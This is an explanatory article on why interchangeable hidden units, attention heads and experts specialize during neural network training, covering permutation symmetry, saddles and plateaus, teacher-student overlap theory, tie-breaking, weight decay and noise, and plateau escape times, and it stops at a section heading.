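# How Interchangeable Units Come to Specialize During Neural Network Training

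## What makes units interchangeable, and what counts as specialization?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, built from layers of small parts, or *units*, that share the same form. A unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head in a language model, or an expert in a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples. By the end of training, the units do different jobs, though the designer didn't assign a job to any particular unit. Researchers call this process specialization. In a language model, for example, some attention heads become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and attend to what followed it, while other heads in the same layer do something else. Specialization needs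 explaining because any two units in a layer could trade places without changing what the network computes.

### The swap that changes nothing

The smallest network with this property has one hidden layer of n units and computes

f(x) = a₁g(w₁·x) + a₂g(w₂·x) + … + aₙg(wₙ·x).

Unit i multiplies the input x by its incoming weights wᵢ, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function g (tanh, say), and adds the outcome to the output with weight aᵢ. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging the pair (w₁, a₁) with the pair (w₂, a₂) changes the list of weights but not the function, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! equivalent arrangements, which is 6 for three units and 3,628,800 for ten. In a deeper network, the counts for the separate layers multiply. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged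 and colleagues (2021) consider a network that has just enough neurons to fit its task perfectly and can do so in only one way, apart from reordering. With hidden layers of width r₁, r₂ and so on, such a network has r₁!·r₂!·… separate perfect settings of its weights.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) applies the same argument to attention heads. A head has query and key matrices, which determine how strongly it weights each token, a value matrix, which determines what it copies from each token, and its own block of the layer's output matrix. If all of these are swapped between two heads, the layer still computes the same function. For experts, the swap must also include the weights that the router (the component that picks experts for each token) uses to score them.

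Some units allow further changes that do not affect the network's function. Flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under known conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering units and flipping signs. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, can have additional redundancies that are harder to list.

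### Identical units stay identical

Suppose two units start with the same weights. Let L be the average over the training examples of a loss ℓ(f(x), y), where y is the target, and let ℓ′ be the derivative of ℓ with respect to the network's output. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂aᵢ = average of ℓ′ · g(wᵢ·x)

∂L/∂wᵢ = average of ℓ′ · aᵢ · g′(wᵢ·x) · x

The factor ℓ′ depends on the output of the whole network, so it is the same for every unit. Everything else on the right involves only the input and unit i's own weights. If w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂, the two units receive identical gradients and identical updates, so they remain identical after this step and, by the same argument, after every later one. Averaging over a random batch doesn't change this, because both units receive the same batch.

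For example, suppose two tanh units share a single input, all four weights equal 0.5, the input and target are both 1, and the loss is ½(f − y)². Each unit produces tanh(0.5) = 0.4621, so the output is 0.5 × 0.4621 + 0.5 × 0.4621 = 0.4621 and the error f − y is −0.5379. For both units, the gradient with respect to the outgoing weight a is −0.5379 × 0.4621 = −0.2486, and the gradient with respect to the incoming weight w is −0.5379 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4621²) = −0.2115. One gradient step of size 0.1 moves both outgoing weights to 0.5249 and both incoming weights to 0.5212. The output rises toward the target, to 0.5024, but the two units still have identical weights. However long training continues, the pair can compute only what a single tanh unit with twice the outgoing weight could.

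Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, make the same point about a network whose weights all start at zero. Each hidden layer behaves as if it had one neuron, however many it has. The usual remedy is to draw the initial weights at random.

Şimşek and colleagues prove a general version, along with a partial converse. Both hold under gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for any smooth loss that is symmetric in its units. Units that start identical stay identical, and units that start distinct can merge only in the limit of infinite time.

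### Saddles and plateaus

A toy example from Şimşek and colleagues shows what the symmetry does to training. Two units have one weight each, and the loss is

log(1 + ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²]).

The loss reaches zero when the weights add up to 3 and multiply to 2, which happens at (1, 2) and (2, 1). These are the same solution with the units relabelled. If both weights start out equal, gradient flow keeps them equal and stops where each is the cube root of 3, about 1.44, and the loss is roughly 0.01. This point is a saddle, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, here when one weight grows and the other shrinks by the same amount.

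A run that starts with a tiny difference between the weights comes close to the saddle, slows down because the gradient there is small, and eventually leaves as the difference grows. The slow stretch appears as a plateau on a graph of loss against training time. The escape time is how long the difference takes to grow large enough to end the plateau. The result about distinct units implies that gradient flow cannot cross the line w₁ = w₂, so a run that starts with w₁ smaller than w₂ ends at (1, 2), and one that starts with w₁ larger ends at (2, 1).

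### Overlaps and the teacher-student setup

For most real tasks, there is no list of the roles that units should fill, so it is hard to tell when a unit has taken one on. Theorists get around this with the teacher-student setup, in which a fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network of similar form, the student, trains on those labels. Each hidden unit of the teacher defines one role. Theorists measure whether a student unit has taken on that role by the overlap, or inner product, of the two units' weight vectors. They also use overlaps among the student units to measure how alike those units are.

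The classic analysis is Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. They fixed all outgoing weights at 1 and trained only the incoming ones, with a fresh random example at every step. The expected error then depends on the weights only through the overlaps. For three student units and three teacher units, fifteen changing numbers describe the whole course of training, even if every unit has thousands of weights: nine student-teacher overlaps, three overlaps between pairs of student units, and the three squared lengths of the student vectors.

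Saad and Solla gave the teacher three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and started the student with overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹². The student units soon reached a symmetric state, in which each had the same overlap with every teacher unit. The error stalled in this state, where the theory gives an overlap of about 0.26 and an error of about 0.02 for small learning rates. The state is a saddle, so the tiny initial differences grew until each student unit aligned with one teacher unit and lost its overlap with the other two, and the error fell towards zero. Saad and Solla describe which student unit aligned with which teacher unit as a matter of "arbitrary labeling".

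More recent work extends this setup to structured inputs and attention. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) reports the same sequence for inputs with hidden structure: student units first correlate about equally with all teacher units, then each correlates strongly with only one as the student units become less correlated with one another. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) measure each head's overlap with the directions that carry signal in the data, and separately the overlaps between heads.

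### Different is not yet specialized

The distinction between the two families of overlaps matters because units can differ without specializing. Units are differentiated if they differ from one another in any way, but specialized only if they have different overlaps with the features of the task. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) gives the simplest form of this criterion. Let R be a student unit's overlap with its counterpart in the teacher, and S its overlap with each of the other teacher units. The student is unspecialized if R = S and specialized if R ≠ S. Specialization includes the case R < S, where the unit overlaps less with its counterpart than with the other teacher units. The definition does not use C, the overlap between student units.

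The units on Saad and Solla's plateau are differentiated but unspecialized. At any appreciable learning rate, the student vectors differed slightly because each had a component at right angles to all the teacher vectors, and these components were typically unrelated from one student unit to the next. Anyone inspecting the weights could have told the units apart, but the differences had nothing to do with the task and raised the error. The values below are for their three-unit case.

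| State of the student | Overlaps of one student unit with the three teacher units | Overlap between two student units | Squared length of a student vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Differentiated, not specialized | 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.2 | more than 0.2 |
| Specialized | 1, 0, 0 (in some order) | 0 | 1 |

The gap between being different and being specialized is even larger in wide networks. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies student networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the student units differ thoroughly before training begins, while their overlaps with any given teacher unit are only of order 1/√d, or about 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. In the first two stages of training,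 the loss falls as the student as a whole learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, but no student unit matches any particular teacher unit. Student units come to match particular teacher units only in a third stage, so neither a falling loss nor a visible difference between units proves that they have specialized.

### What a seed can change

A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks that differ in two ways, which have very different consequences for anyone studying those networks.

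One possible difference between two networks is a relabelling, in which the same roles exist in both but different units fill them, as with (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the toy example. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) treats this as common, with independent runs often realizing essentially the same set of features in a layer and differing mainly by a permutation. If unit 7 detects dates in one network, the relabelled network still has a date detector in that layer, but it is a different unit.

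The two networks may instead have found different solutions, where a role present in one is missing from the other or they divide the task differently. Then even the statement about the layer may not hold. Şimşek and colleagues trained students with five hidden units on a teacher with four, from 50 random starting points, and only a fraction of the runs reached zero loss. Reordering units never changes the loss, so the networks from the failed runs can't be reordered versions of the successful ones. Students with 45 hidden units consistently reached zero loss.

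Telling the cases apart is harder when two runs have the same loss. Zhou and colleagues search over all pairings of student and teacher units for the one with the largest total overlap, which makes the score independent of how either network numbers its units. The same kind of matching can compare two trained networks. Comparing outputs can also help, since relabelled networks must agree on every input. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, compared both weights and outputs for a 12-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits with half of the labels corrupted. Changing the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer can represent altered which units in the last hidden layer died out in about 48% of cases. Pairs of networks trained from nearly identical starts disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. Relabelling could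 explain much of the difference in which units survived, but not the disagreement in outputs. Agreement on the other 97% of inputs does not show that units play the same roles in both networks.

If two networks have more units than they need, they may compute the same function without a one-to-one matching between their units. Two units with equal incoming weights can share a role, since any split of their total outgoing weight gives the same function. A unit can also sit idle with an outgoing weight of zero. Şimşek and colleagues show that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join all the separate reordered solutions into one connected set, so a network could move from one ordering of its units to another without the loss rising.

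## What breaks the tie between identical units, and what restores it?

Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical unless something affects them differently. In ordinary training, random initial weights, dropout, or rounding differences in the hardware can separate them. Weight decay and gradient noise can make differing units more alike. The number of distinct units in a trained network depends on both kinds of effect.

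### Three ways to break the tie

Almost all networks start from random weights. A common scheme for ReLU units draws each incoming weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Two units then practically never start with the same weights, so they are not exactly tied when training begins.

Which weights are random affects how well a network performs. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (*Beyond Signal Propagation*, 2020) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They gave groups of units the same incoming weights but drew all the outgoing weights at random. Such copies can separate because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. After 7,500 training steps, however, networks that had started with fewer distinct units made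 more errors on new images. Some results suggested that including the copies was worse than leaving them out. Adding a little independent noise to each copy largely removed the disadvantage.

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step. If it switches off one of two identical units, only the other one's weights change in that step. In the earlier example, two tanh units have weights that all equal 0.5. If dropout switches off the second unit for one step of size 0.1, the first unit's outgoing weight rises to 0.5355 and its incoming weight to 0.5302, while the second unit's weights stay at 0.5. These figures ignore the rescaling that most versions of dropout apply. From then on, the two units receive different gradients even when both are active.

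Rounding can break the tie because computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute parts of a long sum in parallel, and the order in which they combine them can vary. Two units that should receive the same gradient can therefore end up with weights that differ in the last digit.

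### What minibatch noise can and cannot do

The randomness from training on small random batches cannot separate identical units, since they receive the same batch. Random errors in the labels can't either, because they enter the gradient only through the shared factor ℓ′.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set as a set of weight settings that training cannot leave once it enters, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate (the size of the training steps). For every pair of units in a hidden layer, the settings that make the two identical form an invariant set. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has 9,900 such sets.

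These sets come from the architecture. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, prove that in generic two-layer networks, symmetry accounts for every set that gradient flow cannot leave regardless of the data and the loss. In their smallest example, which has two units with exponential activation and a single input, the only such restriction is that identical units stay identical and distinct units stay distinct.

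Minibatch noise does affect units that already differ. Let d be a small difference between two units along one direction. Swapping the units changes the sign of d but not the loss, so the loss on any batch has no term proportional to d. For small d it is approximately a constant plus ½hd², where the curvature h varies from batch to batch. A gradient step with learning rate η then gives

new d = (1 − ηh) · d.

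Minibatch noise can scale an existing difference d between two units but cannot create one, so if d is zero, it stays zero. Otherwise, a batch with negative h enlarges the difference, and one with a small positive h shrinks it.

Noise that is independent for each weight can make identical units differ. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2024) proposes two ways to keep training from getting trapped in symmetric states. One adds a little random noise to every gradient, and the other shifts every weight by a small, fixed random amount, which removes the symmetry itself.

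### ConstNet: training from identical features

Blumenfeld and colleagues also tested how small a tie-breaker can be. They built an image classifier, ConstNet, with about 17 million parameters and up to 640 channels per layer. A channel is a unit that applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The first layer averaged the colours of the image and gave each of its channels an identical copy of the result. Most later layers started with all weights at zero, and skip connections carried the signal around them unchanged. All channels in a layer therefore computed the same thing at the start.

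Blumenfeld and colleagues trained ConstNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With GPU rounding differences as the only tie-breaker, it reached 95.37% accuracy on test images, compared with 95.40% for the same architecture with random initial weights. With deterministic GPU computation and no dropout, it reached only 24.79%, while guessing would give 10%. Rounding differences alone were thus enough for ConstNet to perform about as well as a randomly initialized network.

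Training was much less reliable with 200 epochs. The table shows test accuracy for networks that started with identical features. Dropout, where used, switched off 0.1% of units.

| GPU and number format | No tie-breaker | Rounding only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080, 32-bit | 24.96% | 94.09% | 92.72% | 94.83% |
| RTX 2080, 32-bit | 24.80% | 77.81% | 92.69% | 94.78% |
| RTX 2080, 16-bit | 22.55% | 38.61% | 91.99% | 94.58% |

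Runs in the rounding-only column varied widely around their averages. On the GTX 1080, about a third of the runs broke the tie too late to have enough time to learn. On the RTX 2080 with 32-bit numbers, more than half of the runs ended below 80%. Some runs stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs before they began to improve. The researchers usually ran six seeds per setting, so these fractions are rough, but the pattern fits a slow escape from a saddle, where a 300-epoch run can still learn after a delay that would leave a 200-epoch run too little time. Dropout alone fell short because the standard setup did not apply it to the first layer, so the channels there remained identical.

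A difference that arises in one layer must also survive passing through the other layers. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed this with a second network, LeakyNet, in which each layer could start by either passing each channel on separately or replacing every channel with the average of them all. The two have the same effect while the channels are identical, but averaging removes most of any difference that has arisen earlier. LeakyNet reached 94.05% accuracy when none of its 13 layers averaged, 87.85% when five did, 44.89% when seven did, and 29.77% when all 13 did.

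The way the tie broke had little effect on how different the channels became. In almost all layers of ConstNet, the average correlation between the channels' weights converged to similar values whether training started from identical features or random weights. This correlation measures differentiation rather than specialization, but the matching accuracies suggest that the differences were about equally useful.

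### Weight decay pulls units together

Weight decay keeps weights small by adding γ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. Ziyin proves that for any two interchangeable units with different weights, there is a value of γ above which the loss would be lower if both units took the average of their weights.

The proof for two units takes only a few lines. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lists of weights belonging to each unit, and let m be their average. Then

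|θ₁|² + |θ₂|² = 2|m|² + ½|θ₁ − θ₂|².

The left side is the sum of squared weights before the units merge. If both units take the weights m, the sum becomes 2|m|², so the penalty falls by ½γ|θ₁ − θ₂|². Merging may also raise the error on the data, by an amount Δ. The total loss falls if the saving is larger than the cost, that is, if

γ > 2Δ / |θ₁ − θ₂|².

So the weight decay needed to merge a pair of units depends on how much their difference contributes to the task. If it contributes little, the pair has a small Δ and merges under weak weight decay. A pair that performs two useful functions can stay separate under much stronger weight decay.

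In the earlier toy loss, which has solutions at (1, 2) and (2, 1), moving both weights from (1, 2) to their average of 1.5 raises the data loss from 0 to about 0.031. The squared difference between the weights is 1, so merging them lowers the total loss if γ is above 0.062. The units actually merge at weaker weight decay than this, because they can first move closer together. At γ = 0.01, the total loss is lowest when the weights are about 1.09 and 1.85. At γ = 0.02, they are about 1.25 and 1.64. From about γ = 0.024, the total loss is lowest when the weights are equal.

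Ziyin also proves a global version. If the curvature of the data loss never falls below some fixed limit, then every minimum is symmetric once γ exceeds some finite value. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this value lies in the range people use in practice.

To test whether ordinary weight decay has a visible effect, Ziyin trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Ziyin measured how strongly the activity of each pair of units in a 128-unit layer near the output correlated across 2,000 test images. With weight decay of 0.001, the units fell into blocks whose members responded alike, which were rare without weight decay. Both runs used minibatches, so gradient noise alone does not explain the difference. However, units that respond alike need not have identical weights.

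### Gradient noise can pull units together too

Ziyin and Chen and colleagues show that minibatch noise can hinder units from escaping a saddle, because repeatedly multiplying the difference between them by a random factor can shrink it even if the factor is greater than 1 on average.

Suppose the factor 1 − ηh is equally likely to be 1.6 or 0.5 at each step. Its average is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full dataset would enlarge the difference by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. With random batches, a typical run of 100 steps has 50 of each factor. Each pair multiplies the difference by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so after 100 steps the difference is about 70,000 times smaller than at the start. Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on the average of log|1 − ηh|. If this average is negative, the difference shrinks towards zero, even at a saddle that full-batch training would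 leave.

Expanding the logarithm for small learning rates gives an approximate condition. The units become more alike if

η > −2 · average(h) / average(h²),

where h now includes the contribution from weight decay. At a saddle the average of h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive, and noise wins only if the learning rate is high enough. The more h varies between batches, the lower this threshold becomes. Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition with a continuous-time approximation of training, in which the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size.

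After long training runs, several layers of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent units. A longer initial phase at a high learning rate did the same, and it also led to better test accuracy after the rate was lowered. Merging can thus be useful, probably because it removes differences between units that would otherwise fit noise in the data.

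Chen and colleagues counted a unit as independent only if its weights were not close to zero and it was not a near copy of another unit, so a lower count can reflect more dead units as well as more duplicates. Batch size had complex effects, although the theory suggests that smaller batches should act much like higher learning rates. Even in a network with only two hidden units, adding more noise to the labels sped up the merging only up to a threshold, beyond which the merging weakened.

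Random factors can shrink the difference between two units almost to zero without removing it, which leaves them near copies rather than exact ones. Lowering the learning rate can then let the difference grow again. Chen and colleagues worked this out for a linear network, where directions that collapse at a high learning rate can recover after the rate drops. The directions closest to zero take the longest to recover.

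### Does symmetry explain stepwise learning in general?

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine these results into a much broader hypothesis that training consists mainly of jumps between states with different amounts of symmetry. When a symmetry breaks, the network gains usable parameters and the loss drops. When weight decay or noise restores a symmetry, the network becomes simpler. They suggest that this process also determines how complex a trained network is and how its layers come to represent the data.

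A network that starts in a symmetric state provably trains exactly like a model with fewer parameters, as long as nothing breaks the symmetry. This explains why a symmetric state limits what a network can learn, but it does not show that networks usually pass through a series of such states.

Ziyin and colleagues rely on small experiments. In the main one, they trained a student network with five layers of up to 64 tanh units to match a teacher network of the same form, using 300 examples and no weight decay. They sorted the first-layer units by the size of their weights and tracked the 63 distances between neighbours in that order. The loss fell rapidly around when distances crossed a chosen threshold and stayed flat in between. Networks with quadratic and sine activations gave similar results.

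This supports the hypothesis for networks that start close to a symmetric state, as these did with their near-zero initial weights. It does not establish causation, because distances between units can grow quickly only when weights are changing quickly, and the loss tends to fall at such times anyway. The distances also measure how much units differ from one another, so they cannot show whether a unit has aligned with a particular unit of the teacher. In the wide networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, units differ from the start, so the separation of nearly identical units cannot explain why the loss still falls in stages.

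The evidence on restoration is somewhat stronger, because some of the experiments changed a suspected cause. With weight decay of 0.01, student networks ended up with more near-identical pairs of units when the researchers added noise to the labels, weakened the inputs or used a teacher with fewer units. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, showed the same trends. In another experiment, images of the same class produced almost the same activity just before the output of an ordinary ResNet18, but clear variation within each class remained when the researchers trained the network without its parameter symmetries. This suggests that symmetry helps compress representations, but the experiment did not test whether symmetry causes sudden drops in the loss.

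Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that after training with weight decay or noise, any two units in a layer are either identical or at least some minimum distance apart. This would limit the number of distinct units, however wide the layer. They prove a special case, which applies only to the best possible solution and assumes that the loss becomes smoother as the number of active units grows. They explain the effect of noise with a physical analogy, in which training drifts towards "colder" regions with less gradient noise, and acknowledge that a formal treatment is missing.

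They also consider that symmetry alone may not be enough, since most of their examples also need weight decay or noise, and that some of the phenomena may occur without symmetry. The amount of data matters too, even without gradient descent. In *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, Hou, Wong and Huang (2019) analysed Bayesian inference in a model with two hidden units and found that the symmetry between them can break as the number of examples grows.

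## How long do hidden units stay alike, and how much data do they need to differ?

Once something has broken the tie between two units, the difference between them still has to grow before they do different jobs. That takes training time, and it also takes enough examples to show that the task has more than one role to fill. Physicists have worked out both requirements for the soft committee machine, the kind of two-layer network that Saad and Solla trained. It computes

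f(x) = Σᵢ g(wᵢ·x),

where i runs over the K hidden units. Since all the outgoing weights are fixed at the same value, the units are like committee members with equal votes, and "soft" means that the votes are graded rather than yes or no. In most of this work, the student and the teacher both have K units, the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to one another, and each input is a list of D independent random numbers from a normal distribution.

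### From weights to overlaps

Saad and Solla analysed one-pass training, in which the student sees each example once. Time t is then the number of examples so far divided by D. On each example, the weights of student unit i change by

(η/D) · δᵢ · x, where δᵢ = g′(wᵢ·x) · (teacher's output − student's output)

and η is the learning rate. Let bₙ be the weight vector of teacher unit n, and Rᵢₙ its overlap with student unit i. Taking the inner product of the change with bₙ shows that one example alters Rᵢₙ by (η/D) · δᵢ · (bₙ·x). This is tiny when D is large, so the overlap moves noticeably only after a number of examples comparable to D, and by then the random parts have mostly averaged out. What remains is a smooth equation:

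dRᵢₙ/dt = η · average of δᵢ(bₙ·x).

The overlap Qᵢₖ between two student units follows a similar equation with one extra term, which arises because each example moves both units along the same x:

dQᵢₖ/dt = η · average of [δᵢ(wₖ·x) + δₖ(wᵢ·x)] + η² · average of δᵢδₖ.

The averages depend only on the joint distribution of the numbers wᵢ·x and bₙ·x. When the inputs are normally distributed, this distribution is also normal and its covariances are the overlaps, so the equations don't require the individual weights. Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* gives all the averages explicitly for g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function much like tanh. Units with such a function are called sigmoidal.

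In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that, over any fixed time t, the expected gap between the real overlaps and the solution of this method's equations is at most a constant divided by √D. In their experiments, the error in single training runs with 784 inputs closely followed the prediction. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, derived corresponding equations for ReLU units and saw similar behaviour in their first experiments.

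### How a small difference ends the plateau

For small learning rates, the overlap that all pairs of student and teacher units share on the plateau is R* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)). To see how the student leaves this state, Saad and Solla raised each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit to R* + u and lowered its overlaps with the others to R* − u/(K − 1). While u is small, most terms in the equations cancel, and the difference grows in proportion to its own size:

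du/dt = r·u, where r = η · (2/π) · R* · (K/(2K + 1))^(3/2).

The solution is u = u₀e^(rt), where u₀ is the initial difference. Setting u equal to the threshold at which the plateau ends and solving for t gives the escape time:

t = (1/r) · ln(threshold/u₀).

With random initial weights, the initial difference u₀ is typically about 1/√D, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. If r = 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the escape time is 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2. It falls to 7.8 if u₀ is 0.02 and rises to 13.8 if u₀ is 0.001, so a 20-fold range in the initial difference changes the escape time by less than a factor of two. Models of attention heads give the same logarithmic dependence.

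Growth is much slower in Saad and Solla's three-unit example. With η = 0.1, the formula gives r = 0.0046. A difference of 0.01 would then take about 1,000 units of time to reach 1, or 10 million examples with 10,000 inputs. Saad and Solla started their overlaps at no more than 10⁻¹², which makes the estimated wait about six times longer. Random vectors would have overlaps that small only with around 10²⁴ inputs, so the plateaus Saad and Solla plotted are much longer than those from an ordinary random start. These estimates assume exponential growth up to the threshold, but the growth rate changes once u is large, which shifts the escape time by an amount that does not depend on u₀.

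The loss curve can still look flat when this specialization is well under way. Saad and Solla found that a small u leaves the expected error unchanged to first order, so the error falls only in proportion to u². When u is a tenth of its size at the end of the plateau, the error has fallen only about a hundredth as much as it will have by then. The student units' overlaps with the teacher separate before the student units become less similar to one another.

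### What the seed changes

The seed sets u₀. To separate its effect from that of D, write u₀ = |z|/√D, where z is a random number of ordinary size whose distribution does not depend on D. The escape time becomes

t = (1/2r) · ln D + (1/r) · ln(threshold) − (1/r) · ln|z|.

The first term is the same for every seed and grows with the logarithm of D. The last term varies between seeds, but its spread does not depend on D. A seed that starts with half the usual difference takes (ln 2)/r longer to reach the threshold, or 1.4 time units for r = 0.5, whether the network has a hundred inputs or a million. In the table, z follows a standard normal distribution, r is still 0.5 and the threshold is 1.

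| Inputs D | Mean escape time | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 15% |

In relative terms, the escape time therefore becomes more predictable as the network grows, but slowly. The drop after the plateau also looks sharper relative to the whole run, because its duration is a fixed multiple of 1/r while the wait before it grows with ln D. Doubling the wait relative to the drop requires squaring the number of inputs, D. The drop would become a true phase transition in training time only for infinite D.

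The delays are skewed toward long values, because |z| can come very close to zero but rarely exceeds 2. In about 8% of cases |z| is below 0.1, which adds at least 4.6 time units compared with |z| = 1. In real networks, several differences grow at once and the escape depends on their combined size, so long delays should be rarer when K is larger.

The initial weights may not be the only source of variation. The theorem of Goldt and colleagues allows random deviations of order 1/√D during training, which is also the typical size of u₀. Student units that already differ respond differently to the same example, so the order of the data can increase or reduce the starting difference.

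### How plateau length depends on width and initial variance

For wide networks, Saad and Solla's growth rate approaches η/(2πK), so doubling the width of both networks at a fixed learning rate makes the plateau roughly twice as long. The growth rate is proportional to the overlap between each student unit and each teacher unit, and that overlap is smaller in wider networks.

Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, widened the student but kept the teacher at two units. They divided the student's output by its width, K, to keep the total comparable. The plateau's height did not change, but its length grew in proportion to K. Here the plateau lengthened because dividing the output by K also divides each unit's gradient by K. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to K, the curves for different widths coincided. After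 the plateau, the student units specialized in groups. In a student with four units, two aligned with each teacher unit.

Richert and colleagues also varied the size of the initial overlaps, and wrote that the plateau length is "inversely proportional to the logarithm of the variance". Zhou and colleagues describe older results in similar terms. Taken literally, this disagrees with the derivation. If the initial overlaps have variance v, a typical u₀ is √v, and the escape time is

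t = (1/2r) · ln(1/v) + (1/r) · ln(threshold).

Plateau length therefore increases linearly with ln(1/v). With r = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, cutting v from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ doubles the escape time from 9.2 to 18.4, whereas a length proportional to 1/ln(1/v) would halve. Richert and colleagues also write that the escape time is proportional to the learning rate, although their result on width implies that it is inversely proportional.

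Other features of the task and the training method also affect the growth rate:

- **Similar teacher units.** Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more alike.
- **The algorithm.** In the same study, the plateau disappeared under natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to how strongly the weights affect the output, provided that the learning rate was very low. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports much shorter plateaus with an update rule optimized for fast learning, and attributes this to larger fluctuations that help to break the symmetry.
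- **The inputs.** *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) compares a two-unit student on flower measurements, handwritten digits and random numbers, and reports that the choice of data can change the learning curve dramatically. For inputs whose variance differs between directions according to a power law, *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) gives an escape time proportional to M²/(ηL), where M is the number of hidden units and L the number of distinct variances.

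The M² in the last result may be consistent with Saad and Solla's linear growth. Dividing both networks' outputs by √K would cut the effective learning rate by a factor of K and turn their 2πK into 2πK².

The logarithmic dependence on u₀ holds more generally than any particular value of r, because it follows whenever a small difference grows at a rate proportional to its size. A task may also produce several plateaus in a row, each with its own growth rate.

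### Why too little data keeps units alike

In one-pass training, more time always means more data. With a fixed training set of P examples, the student can be trained for any length of time, but P may be too small to favour specialization at all.

The equilibrium theory answers this without following a training run. It treats training as a random draw from all possible students, in which the probability of a student is proportional to

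exp(−β × total error on the P examples).

The number β is the inverse training temperature. When β is close to zero, the training error hardly affects which students are drawn. As β grows towards infinity, the draw narrows to the students with the lowest training error.

Any one specialized student is more likely to be drawn than an unspecialized one because it makes smaller errors, but there are far more unspecialized students. The free energy accounts for both effects. It is β times the total error, minus the logarithm of the number of weight settings that share the same overlaps. In a large network, nearly every draw comes from the state with the lowest free energy. The error counts for more as P grows, so with enough examples the specialized state has the lowest free energy.

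The calculation is simplest for small β and many hidden units. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, worked it out for sigmoidal units. Let Δ = R − S be the difference between a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with each of the others. Relative to the unspecialized state, and per weight, their free energy is

F(Δ) = −½ ln(1 − Δ²) − a·G(Δ), where a = βP/(DK).

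The first term is the cost of specialization, about ½Δ² when Δ is small. G(Δ) is the amount by which specialization lowers the error:

- for sigmoidal units, G(Δ) = (2/π) arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ/π, or about Δ³/(24π) for small Δ
- for ReLU units, G(Δ) = [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ arcsin Δ − 1]/(2π), or about Δ²/(4π) for small Δ

The ReLU formula follows from Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*.

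### Abrupt for sigmoidal units, continuous for ReLU

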